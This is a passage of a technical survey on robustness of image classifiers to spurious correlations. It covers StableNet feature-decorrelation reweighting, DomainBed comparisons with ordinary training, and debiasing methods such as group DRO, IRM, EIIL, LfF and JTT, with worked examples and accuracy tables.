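The choice of test environments also affects the averages. In the SVI and SAWA simulations, half of the range of test environments reverses the correlation found in training, and ordinary regression does worst in that half. If such reversals are rare outside simulations, the same methods could rank differently there.

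Even within these simulations, the ranking depends on details that an analyst may be unable to check. With 1,000 examples and the same strength of selection, SRDO did worse than ordinary regression (0.60 against 0.44) when only the stable inputs were strongly correlated with one another, but did better (0.49 against 0.60) when both kinds of input had correlations of 0.7. Analysts can measure the correlations, but they cannot tell which case applies without knowing which inputs are stable.

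## Image experiments with reweighted training

In a table of patient records, temperature and the sticker on the chart have separate columns, so an algorithm can weight the rows until the two columns are independent. A photograph has pixels instead of columns for ears or water, and the same pixel may show a dog in one picture and a lake in the next. StableNet, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, therefore weights training images according to features that a deep network learns, and updates the weights as the features change.

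### How StableNet works

The first part of an image classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the second part predicts the label from them. ResNet-18, the 18-layer network used in most of the experiments, computes 512 features. StableNet searches for weights for the training images that make every pair of features independent.

Removing the covariance between features would not be enough. In the temperature example, the sticker depends on S² but has no covariance with S. StableNet exposes such dependence by passing each feature through random cosine functions, called random Fourier features:

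h(x) = √2 · cos(ωx + φ)

The method draws ω from a standard normal distribution and φ uniformly from 0 to 2π. If ω is 1 and φ is 0, h is 1.41 for a normal temperature and 0.76 for one that is too high or too low. This transformed temperature has a correlation of −0.78 with the sticker, so a test that measures only covariances can now detect the link. A single cosine may miss some kinds of dependence, but Zhang and colleagues consider five per feature sufficient.

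The weights average 1 and minimise

Σ_{i<j} ‖ Cov_w( u(Z_i), v(Z_j) ) ‖²

Here Z_i and Z_j are two features, u and v are their sets of five cosines, and Cov_w is the covariance in the weighted data. The double bars denote the sum of the squares of the 25 covariances between the two sets. The printed formula for Cov_w multiplies both cosines by the image's weight, so the weight enters each product twice. A weighted covariance should use it only once. With the printed formula, a loss of zero would not mean independence.

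A network trains on small batches of images, and a few dozen images say little about how features depend on each other in the whole dataset. Weighting all images at once would take too much memory. StableNet's compromise is to keep a store of features and weights from earlier batches. For each new batch, it takes these steps:

1. Compute the features of the new images and add the saved features to them.
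2. Adjust the weights of the new images to reduce the dependence between features in the combined set, leaving the saved weights alone.
3. Update the network to reduce its weighted classification error on the new images.
4. Blend the new features and weights into the saved ones.

After training, the network classifies images without any weights.

The blending in step 4 replaces each saved feature vector Z_G with α·Z_G + (1 − α)·Z_L, where Z_L comes from the new batch. StableNet keeps several stores with different values of α, so some retain older batches for longer. But each saved vector mixes features from unrelated images. If α is 0.9, it varies about as much as an average over 19 images. Such averages preserve linear correlations, but their distribution tends towards a normal one, in which uncorrelated features are also independent. The stores therefore do not represent well the nonlinear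 dependence that the cosines are meant to detect.

### Results under four kinds of shift

Zhang and colleagues used four datasets. PACS shows seven kinds of object in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines photographs from four collections and covers five categories. NICO has 19 categories with ten contexts each, such as "on grass" or "running". MNIST-M has handwritten digits on backgrounds cut from 200 photographs.

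In the classic setting, the network trains on similar numbers of images from three styles or collections and then classifies images from the fourth. In the unbalanced setting, one of the three supplies most of the training images. For example, one network trained on 2,048 paintings, 405 cartoons and 405 photographs before classifying sketches. The flexible setting also varies the mixture by category, so most training images of dogs might be cartoons and most of guitars might be photographs. In the adversarial setting, one photograph supplies most of the backgrounds for a digit in training, then appears behind a different digit in the test.

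The table gives accuracy in per cent when the dominant source is five times as large as each of the others. For MNIST-M, the dominant source instead supplies 95% of a digit's backgrounds. The ERM column shows results for a plain ResNet-18, except on MNIST-M, where all methods used a small four-layer network. Of the competing methods, RSC suppresses the features that a network relies on most, JiGen also trains the network to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the images, and DG-MMLD sorts the images into domains it infers.

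| Dataset and setting | ERM | StableNet | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, unbalanced | 72.93 | 79.66 | 76.06 (RSC) |
| VLCS, unbalanced | 61.54 | 67.99 | 64.54 (JiGen) |
| NICO, unbalanced and flexible | 51.71 | 59.76 | 57.59 (RSC) |
| MNIST-M, unbalanced, flexible and adversarial | 66.11 | 75.46 | 71.39 (DG-MMLD) |
| PACS, classic | 79.90 | 84.69 | 85.15 (RSC) |
| VLCS, classic | 72.48 | 77.65 | 76.18 (DG-MMLD) |

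The MNIST-M results are the most informative because Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of the spurious correlation. With random backgrounds, StableNet gained only 0.4 percentage points over ERM. The gain was 1.6 points when one photograph supplied half of a digit's backgrounds, 5.6 points at 80% and about 9 points at 95%. The gain should grow in this way if reweighting works by weakening the correlation. StableNet's accuracy still fell by 22 points between random backgrounds and the strongest correlation, compared with 31 points for ERM, so it prevented less than a third of ERM's drop. At 80%, DG-MMLD did slightly better than StableNet.

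The gains in the classic setting are harder to interpret because nobody had arranged a spurious correlation there. They were 4.8 points on PACS and 5.2 on VLCS, not far below the 6.7 and 6.5 points in the unbalanced setting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that subtle correlations between relevant and irrelevant features remain even in balanced data. The weights might also help in other ways, such as by making it harder for the network to memorise typical images.

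Some of the differences could also be due to chance. On PACS, ERM scored 78.1% when the dominant style was three times as large as each of the others, but 75.5% when it was only twice as large, even though the second mixture was more even and had more training images. Each figure is an average of three runs. RSC's half-point lead in the classic setting and StableNet's smallest leads over its rivals are therefore little evidence of a real difference. The rivals also ran with the settings from their original papers, which suited other mixtures of data.

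### Independence of learned features

The theorems on independence weights assume a fixed list of inputs, some stable and some unstable, but a network can mix the two within a single feature. Suppose D measures how dog-like an image is and W measures how watery it is. The two are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. A network might compute D + W and D − W instead of D and W. The covariance of these two features is Var(D) − Var(W), which is zero, so they are independent. Equal weights therefore already minimise StableNet's loss, and reweighting leaves the correlation between dogs and water in the training data.

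Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*, raise the same problem for methods that train a network to separate causal from non-causal features. Many different choices of "causal" feature can fit the same data, even if each is independent of the non-causal ones. They add a second requirement, which StableNet lacks, that an object's causal feature should not change with the style of the picture. They approximate this by randomly altering the style of training images.

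Exact independence also cannot be achieved in practice. The 512 features of ResNet-18 form 130,816 pairs, but PACS contains only 9,991 images, so there are at most 9,991 weights to adjust. In general, so few weights cannot remove even the linear correlations between all pairs, let alone the nonlinear dependence.

Some of the experiments rule out independence by design. In one version of the flexible setting, the training sketches showed only elephants, guitars, horses and houses, and the test sketches showed only dogs, giraffes and people. No weights can make "sketch" independent of "dog" if the training data contain no sketches of dogs. Yet StableNet classified 42% of the test sketches correctly, compared with 24% for ERM. Perhaps simpler features, such as thick outlines or a white background, do occur with dogs in the training cartoons, and the weights weaken their link to the label. This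 is plausible, but it differs from the explanation in the theorems. DG-MMLD, which does not weight images to make features independent, scored 43% on the same sketches.

Zhang and colleagues tested parts of the method separately on NICO. Accuracy rose with the number of cosines and fell when they removed the cosines entirely, which left the weights addressing only linear correlation. This suggests that nonlinear dependence matters in images. Without saved features, results varied noticeably from run to run. A larger store greatly reduced this variation but raised accuracy only slightly. Shuffling the weights among the images would have been a useful further control, because any improvement with shuffled weights could not have come from independence.

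The paper's other evidence about the mechanism is a set of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels where a small change would most affect the score for a class. In the published examples, ResNet-18 responds to both the dog and the water, while StableNet responds mostly to the dog. These maps are weak evidence because they cover a few selected pictures and measure sensitivity to small pixel changes rather than reliance on the background as a whole. A network could respond little to any single pixel of a lake, yet its prediction could still change if the whole lake were removed. Putting the same dogs on different backgrounds and counting the changed predictions would test reliance on the background directly.

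### Independent tests and extensions to graphs

In *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*, Jain, Suggala and Shenoy (2024) at Google Research India compared StableNet with other reweighting methods. They used distribution shifts that were not designed to contain a particular spurious correlation, rather than repeating the original experiments.

| Test images | ERM | StableNet |
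|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples from other sources (Camelyon) | 70.22 | 70.31 |
| Wildlife photographs from cameras in other places (iWildCam) | 71.32 | 71.52 |
| Photographs that earlier networks misclassified (ImageNet-A) | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Retina scans from another country | 86.1 | 86.3 |

StableNet gained at most 0.2 percentage points, compared with 5 to 9 points in most of the original experiments. Jain and colleagues' own method, which learns weights that improve accuracy on the hardest training images, gained between 0.2 and 1.4 points. They had no special reason to get the best out of StableNet because they were proposing a competing method, but they describe it as their method's closest rival on these tests. StableNet's small gain may mean that the spurious correlations in these datasets did not change much, that the relation between image and label also changed, or that StableNet could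 not find useful weights. The accuracies alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Other researchers have applied reweighting to graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule. A graph neural network can learn to predict whether a molecule is toxic, but if most toxic molecules in the training data share a harmless ring of atoms, it may learn to associate the ring with toxicity. *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* (Ma, 2024) describes several methods that adapt stable learning to this problem. One of them, OOD-GNN, follows StableNet closely. It computes a list of features for each graph, measures the dependence between features with random Fourier features, and alternates between updating the graphs' weights and updating the network.

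StableGNN, from *Generalizing Graph Neural Networks on Out-Of-Distribution Graphs* (2021), first groups the points of a graph into larger pieces and computes features for each piece. The ring and the toxic part of a molecule are then more likely to end up in separate features, which reduces the risk of mixing stable and unstable information. The paper tests the method on synthetic data and eight real datasets. Peng Cui, who helped develop StableNet, co-wrote the paper.

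Reweighting graphs also shrinks the effective sample size. To limit this, the L2R-GNN method in *Learning to Reweight for Graph Neural Network* (2023) removes only the correlations between groups of features, as differentiated variable decorrelation does for ordinary inputs. The paper reports large improvements over other methods on several graph benchmarks. Ma's comparison lists neither a causal model nor a theoretical guarantee for L2R-GNN.

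### Comparisons with well-tuned ordinary training

StableNet's gains depend on how well the researchers trained the ERM model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that papers on domain generalisation were hard to compare because they used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. The last is a particular difficulty because every method has settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, that researchers usually choose by accuracy on validation data. If the validation data come from the training styles, the choice may favour a model that fails on the new style. If they come from the test style, the test distribution is no longer unknown.

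Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. They built DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets, nine baseline algorithms and three rules for choosing settings. Carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the best published methods on all datasets.

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) gives DomainBed results for five datasets, with settings chosen on images from the training domains. The table shows ERM and four alternatives.

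| Method | Addition to ERM | PACS | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 85.5 | 63.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Penalty if the best classifier differs between environments | 83.5 | 61.6 |
| GroupDRO | More weight on environments with high loss | 84.4 | 60.9 |
| Mixup | Training on blends of two images | 84.6 | 63.4 |
| MLDG | Practice in transferring from some training domains to others | 84.9 | 63.6 |

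The best of these methods beats ERM by 0.3 percentage points on average, and none beats it on PACS.

*Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (2023) also reports DomainBed results on PACS for RSC, the method that narrowly beat StableNet in the classic setting. RSC beat ERM by 5.3 points in the StableNet paper, but in DomainBed it scored 85.2%, 0.3 points below ERM. DomainBed's network is larger than ResNet-18, so the comparisons are not identical, but they show how much a method's apparent gain can depend on the baseline. StableNet's 4.8-point gain in the classic setting was measured against the same ERM model as RSC's 5.3-point gain. Neither set of DomainBed results includes StableNet, so it's unknown how much of its gain would remain. The gains on MNIST-M are less open to this objection because they grew steadily with the strength of the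 correlation.

Later results have mostly agreed with DomainBed. *Revisiting Invariant Learning for Out-of-Domain Generalization on Multi-Site Mammogram Datasets* (2025) compares methods trained on mammograms from the United States, Portugal and Cyprus and tested on images from Egypt and Sweden. Well-tuned ERM consistently outperformed IRM and VREx, a method that penalises differences in loss between environments. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote in *ODP-Bench* that no current algorithm had shown a significant improvement over ERM, and that stable learning suffers from inflated variance. They based this judgement on earlier literature rather than a new comparison of training methods, but it carries some weight because Cui and StableNet's first author, Xingxuan Zhang, are co-authors.

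ERM can perform as well as the alternatives and still perform badly. Diaz et al. (2026) trained ERM models on CT scans and found that they did well on new CT scans but worse on MRI scans, because their internal features changed with the type of scanner.

ODP-Bench evaluates methods for predicting how accurate an existing model will be on unlabelled images. A hospital could use such predictions to avoid using a model where it is likely to fail. Yu, Li and colleagues tested ten methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most worked well on artificial corruptions such as blur but generally failed on natural distribution shifts. Earlier studies had overestimated how useful the methods would be because they relied mainly on artificial corruptions.

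The largest improvements have come from models with much broader training data. DomainNet contains about 587,000 images of 345 kinds of object in styles that include photographs, paintings and sketches. ERM scores 40.9% on it in DomainBed. The highest score on the leaderboard in HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Domainnet* is 65.5%, and the leading entries build on CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of captioned images from the internet. This gain of almost 25 points is far larger than any difference between training algorithms in DomainBed. But CLIP is also a larger network, and its training data probably includes many paintings and sketches, so these styles are hardly an unknown distribution for it. These models are useful for classifying sketches, but their scores are little evidence of how they would handle a shift that is also missing from the internet, such as a new scanner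 at a particular hospital.

### Whether the benchmarks punish spurious features

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for ERM's success in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that many popular benchmarks lack shifts that make relying on a spurious feature harmful, so removing such features brings no benefit.

For example, suppose one classifier uses only an animal's shape and is right 80% of the time everywhere, while another uses only the background, which matches the label in 90% of the training photographs. If the background matches the label in 85% of the test photographs, the correlation has weakened, but the background classifier is still more accurate, at 85% to 80%. The shape classifier does better only if the match rate falls below 80%. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal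 Representation Learning*, an earlier paper on the same question, states more generally that a benchmark is a reliable test of causal features if the spurious correlation reverses in the test data, or if the spurious features become sufficiently uninformative.

Salaudeen and colleagues suggest checking benchmarks by comparing many models. On most benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate on the test distribution, a pattern called accuracy on the line. In the example, this holds when the background matches 85% of the time, because the background classifier is more accurate on both distributions. If the match falls to 30%, the background classifier is still more accurate in training but less accurate in the test. A strong positive correlation between the two accuracies is a sign that the benchmark does not penalise the use of spurious features.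 Salaudeen and colleagues find this correlation in most state-of-the-art benchmarks.

Averages can hide the problem too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search the test images of widely used benchmarks for subsets in which accuracy on the line does not hold. They find such subsets across the benchmarks, and the images in them share recognisable features. The shared features matter because a search through thousands of images will always turn up some on which generally better models happen to do worse. If the images form a meaningful group, such as animals in an unusual habitat, the failure is more likely to recur.

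The argument weakens the case against methods like StableNet, but it does not provide evidence for them. ERM's success on a benchmark without harmful shifts cannot show that removing spurious features is useless. However, many of these benchmarks use real images from different places and sources. If spurious correlations seldom reverse in such data, a method that protects against reversals will seldom be worth using. Testing only on datasets with a reversal would measure how well the method protects against reversals, but it would not measure how often that protection is needed.

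The results for StableNet fit this account. Its largest gain over ERM in the table was on MNIST-M, where Zhang and colleagues moved the backgrounds to other digits, and it barely improved on ERM under the natural shifts that Jain and colleagues used. Datasets such as Waterbirds and CelebA, which debiasing researchers use to measure worst-group accuracy, also contain groups for which the usual correlation is misleading.

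In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen cautions against the tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use, and says that some critical situations require more protection against spurious correlations. For a hospital, a rare reversal of such a correlation may matter more than a small gain in average accuracy.

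### Discarding useful features

Methods that suppress unstable features can also suppress stable ones. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, call this over-invariance. Let Z be the full set of stable features and O a part of it. O is over-invariant if

E_train[Y | O] = E_train[Y | Z], but E_test[Y | O] ≠ E_test[Y | Z]

For example, if every training photograph clearly shows a dog's muzzle and ears, the muzzle alone may be enough to recognise the dog. A method that penalises features for varying between environments might keep the muzzle and drop the ears, although the ears are just as reliable. The network then cannot use the ears to recognise dogs photographed from behind.

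Wang and colleagues tested this in a simulation with eight stable and eight spurious features. The spurious features agreed with the label 70% of the time in training and 30% in the test. After training with IRM or VREx, the networks responded strongly to some stable features and much less to others. But the simulation does not show that this did any harm. Each stable feature had a mean of 10 or −10, depending on the label, and a standard deviation between 0.1 and 5. A single feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 identifies the label almost perfectly, so a network could ignore the noisier ones without losing accuracy. It would lose accuracy only if that feature were missing or altered in new data, as a dog's muzzle is missing from a photo taken from behind.

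The evidence from graphs is closer to practical use. Wang and colleagues found that several invariant-learning methods often relied on only a piece of the relevant part of a graph. When a graph contained several relevant parts, the methods tended to use just one. To address this, the researchers added a second training task in which the network must match two randomly altered versions of the same example, which encourages it to keep more detail. This improved the accuracy of several invariant-learning methods on images, text and graphs.

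These experiments did not include StableNet, which reweights images instead of penalising features. In the dog example, reweighting to make muzzle and ears independent would give more weight to the few photographs that show only one of them, which might encourage the network to learn both. It would also, again, reduce the effective sample size.

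## Image experiments with debiased training

StableNet uses no information about which features of an image are misleading. Debiasing methods usually get some from a label for the misleading attribute, a division of the data into environments, or a guess based on an earlier model's mistakes. Researchers test these methods on images with a known spurious correlation, which they can often control.

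### Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built Colored MNIST from handwritten digits in three steps:

1. Label each image 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip a quarter of the labels at random.
3. Colour each image red or green so that the colour matches the label in 80% of one training environment, 90% of the other and 10% of the test environment.

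A classifier that uses only the digit's shape is right on 75% of both training and test images, while one that uses only the colour is right on 85% of training images and 10% of test images. ERM was 87.4% accurate on the training images but only 17.1% accurate on the test images, where a network trained on greyscale versions of the images was 73.0% accurate. This result depends on the flipped labels, because without them shape would always be right and colour would add nothing.

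Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, appear on an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds appear in a forest. The 4,795 training images include about 3,500 landbirds on land, 1,060 waterbirds on water, 180 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

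The CelebA task is to classify hair in celebrity photographs as blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is sex. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on both datasets. With ERM, average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so waterbirds on land, about 1% of the images, barely affect them. The networks classified almost every training image correctly, including the rare ones, which they had apparently memorised without learning to recognise new ones like them.

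### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, requires a group label for every training image. It replaces the average loss with the average loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} loss(θ; x_i, y_i)

Here θ denotes the network's parameters and n_g the number of images in group g. The version that Sagawa and colleagues use keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats three steps:

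1. Pick a group at random and draw an image from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Update the network on that image, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose four groups each start with a weight of 0.25. Three have a loss of 0.1, and the fourth has a loss of 2. With η = 0.5, after one update for each group, the fourth has a weight of 0.46 and the others have 0.18 each.

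If a new population contains the same groups in different proportions, its average loss cannot exceed the worst group's average loss. This guarantee is statistical and does not require a causal model. It does not cover changes within a group, such as waterbirds photographed at night.

Group DRO did not work reliably with standard training settings, because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group to upweight. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried a much stronger penalty on large parameters and, separately, stopping after one pass through the data. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

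| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Single pass | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Both restrictions prevent the network from fitting all the training data. ERM then gives up accuracy on the rare groups, because they contribute little to the average loss, whereas group DRO cannot.

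Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the group's size. With C = 1, this adds 0.13 for waterbirds on land and 0.02 for landbirds on land. Combined with the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

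The group labels do not have to be perfect. In another experiment on CelebA, the researchers replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was still 78.9%.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Datasets often have environment labels, such as the hospital, but no labels for the misleading attribute. Upweighting the worst environment is then much less useful than upweighting the worst group. In any mixture of the two training environments of Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly 80% to 90% of the time, so it is always a better predictor than shape. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst environment's loss amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses.

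Their alternative is invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It looks for a representation Φ, a function of the image, such that one and the same classifier on top of Φ is optimal in every environment. Checking this directly would require solving an optimisation problem inside another one, so the practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty:

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ( dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ]

R_e is the average loss in environment e, Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero if multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss in that environment.

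Colored MNIST shows how the IRMv1 penalty works if one codes label, shape and colour as +1 or −1 and takes half the squared error as the loss. The best prediction from colour alone is 0.6 times the colour in the first environment and 0.8 times in the second. A compromise of 0.7 is too large for the first and too small for the second, so the derivatives in the penalty are +0.07 and −0.07. The best prediction from shape is 0.5 times the shape in both environments, so both derivatives are zero. However, the average loss is 0.255 for the compromise and 0.375 for shape, while the compromise's squared derivative is only 0.0049 in each environment. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for shape than for the compromise only if λ is above about 24.

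IRM reached 66.9% accuracy on the test environment, compared with 17.1% for ERM and 73.0% for the network trained on grey images. IRM's training accuracy was 70.8%.

Of the methods in this section, IRM has the most explicit causal justification. Arjovsky and colleagues consider all environments that could arise from interventions that leave the expected outcome unchanged given its causes and keep its noise within limits. A predictor is invariant across all of these environments if and only if it uses only the outcome's direct causes. But training data contain only a few environments, and the proof that invariance across those few extends to the rest covers only linear representations. It also requires roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the dimension of the representation. With ten inputs and r = 2, that is 13. The Colored MNIST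 experiment uses two training environments and a nonlinear network, so the theorem doesn't explain its result. The paper leaves the nonlinear case open.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) later showed that IRM can fail when there are too few training environments. The paper studies a model in which an image combines stable features with d_e unstable features, whose link to the label varies between environments. In the linear case with unlimited data, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if the number of environments exceeds d_e. For example, if the unstable features are 50 numbers describing the background, IRM needs 51 environments. With fewer, it relies on unstable features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training loss than the invariant one.

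In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised loss and behaves almost exactly like the invariant predictor on the training environments. On sufficiently different environments, it behaves like ERM, and its accuracy is close to zero if the correlations reverse. The penalty constrains predictions only where there are training data. The same problems affect several proposed alternatives to IRM.

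Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical IRM penalty can fail even on a problem with two binary inputs and unlimited data. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment, while colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. The test loss is 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the simplified version behind IRMv1. All three classify by shape and differ only in how confident their predictions are. The simplified version's predictions are slightly too strong when shape and colour agree and too weak when they disagree. These errors cancel, so rescaling all predictions together would not lower the loss in either training environment, and the penalty is zero.

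IRMv1 is also hard to optimise. According to *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022), the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one often passes through higher losses, even with two binary inputs, so a network that starts near the ERM solution can get stuck there. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that IRM never did better than ERM on a different coloured version of MNIST, in which each label had two colours of its own, with either of two ways of defining the environments. IRM also scored below ERM on the natural image styles in DomainBed.

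A perfect invariant predictor may still not be the one a user wants. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, prove that an invariant predictor has the best worst-case performance if every possible environment has a modified version in which the rest of the image doesn't help predict the label once the stable features are known. For animal photographs, this could be the same animal in the same light in front of a green screen. If every future photograph shows an animal in its natural habitat, no such environment exists, and ignoring the background reduces accuracy for no benefit. If the possible environments include complete darkness, the animal's appearance is not a stable feature either.

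### Inferring the environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, remove the need for environment labels. Their method, EIIL, has three stages:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
2. Hold this model fixed and divide the training examples into two environments so that the IRM penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on the inferred environments with IRM or group DRO.

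If the reference model uses only colour, the division that violates invariance most puts images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label correctly 100% of the time in the first environment and never in the second, while shape does so 75% of the time in both. The accuracy of colour differs much more between these environments than between the original ones, where it is 80% and 90%. EIIL accordingly scored 68.4% on the Colored MNIST test, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM.

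On Waterbirds, EIIL with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. EIIL placed most of the birds on unusual backgrounds in the same inferred environment. It worked better on this dataset with a reference model that had not finished training, perhaps because networks learn the background early.

Creager and colleagues also describe how methods for distribution shift correspond to methods for fairness. An environment plays the same mathematical role as a protected group, and methods in both fields control the same quantities.

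| Quantity | Method for distribution shift | Fairness counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, equal in all known groups | Risk extrapolation (REx) | CVaR fairness |
| Largest loss over unknown groups | Distributionally robust optimisation | Fairness without demographics |
| Average outcome among cases with the same representation, equal in all known groups | IRM | Group sufficiency |
| The same quantity, with inferred groups | EIIL | EIIL |
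| Average prediction among cases with the same outcome, equal in all known groups | Conditional adversarial training (C-DANN) | Equalised odds |

Group sufficiency is closely related to calibration. It requires, for example, that men and women with the same representation repay loans equally often. IRM similarly requires that patients with the same representation have the same outcome equally often at different hospitals. Methods developed for fairness can therefore be used for out-of-distribution generalisation, and vice versa. EIIL was meant for both. In fairness work, the protected attribute is often missing because collecting it is illegal or impractical.

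To test this use, Creager and colleagues altered the Adult census data so that combinations of race and sex predicted income in the training data and the pattern reversed in the test data. Test accuracy was 31.1% for ERM, 61.3% for adversarially reweighted learning (a fairness method that upweights examples with high losses) and 78.8% for EIIL. No model had access to the groups during training. These results show that EIIL can stop a model from using race and sex as proxies, but because the reversal was deliberate and large, they don't show how often models would need this correction.

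EIIL takes its causal motivation from IRM, but its theoretical result assumes a reference model that relies only on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this assumption by varying the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. With more than 20% flipped, colour was the better predictor, the reference model relied on it, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL performed between ERM and IRM. Below 10%, ERM learned shape and did well, whereas EIIL failed. Given a reference model that used only colour, EIIL worked at every level of label flipping.

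### Learning from the mistakes of a first model

Two other methods upweight the examples that a biased model gets wrong, instead of inferring environments. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) first examined when a spurious correlation does harm. They coloured all ten digits of MNIST so that each digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained to recognise digits correctly classified only 50.3% of test images with balanced colours, compared with 96.4% after training on balanced data. A network trained to recognise colours from the same kind of images scored 99.97%. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, but colour is easier to learn than shape. In the digit task, the network also learned the images that fitted the correlation before it learned the exceptions.

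Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks at the same time. The first uses the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual logarithmic loss, this multiplies each example's influence on training by p^q. With q = 0.7, an image with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%, so the network concentrates on whatever it already finds easy. The second network uses the ordinary loss with the weights

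w = loss of first network / (loss of first network + loss of second network)

If the second network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, an image gets a weight of 0.77 when the first network gives that label 0.1, and a weight of 0.13 when it gives 0.9. The exceptions, which the first network gets wrong, therefore count about six times as much as the images it gets right.

The table shows percentage accuracy on test images with balanced colours. Of the three methods, only Group DRO had colour labels.

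| Training images with the usual colour | ERM | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6 | 85.4 | 84.5 |
| 98% | 62.3 | 80.5 | 76.3 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 74.0 | 71.3 |
| 99.5% | 35.3 | 63.4 | 59.7 |

LfF beat group DRO although it used less information. Group DRO depends heavily on regularisation, as the results on Waterbirds and CelebA showed, so one possible reason is that it did not have the best settings here. On a set of small photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur, where 99.5% of the images in each class had the same corruption, LfF raised accuracy from 17.9% to 31.7%, a large relative gain that still left more than two thirds of the predictions wrong.

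*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) simplified the idea. JTT trains an ordinary model for a limited time, collects the training examples it gets wrong, repeats each of these λ times in the training data and trains a final model on the result. On Waterbirds, a first model that classified only by background would get about 240 images wrong. Repeating them 19 times would give them the same total weight as the other 4,555, and background would no longer predict the type of bird.

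Across Waterbirds, CelebA and two language tasks, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ERM but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. It also outperformed LfF and a method that recomputes throughout training which examples have the highest losses, whereas JTT selects them only once.

JTT needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues found that it needs them for a small validation set. Researchers use this set to choose how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassifies, because average accuracy is a poor basis for these choices. On Waterbirds, for example, a researcher choosing by average accuracy would prefer ERM to the adjusted group DRO model.

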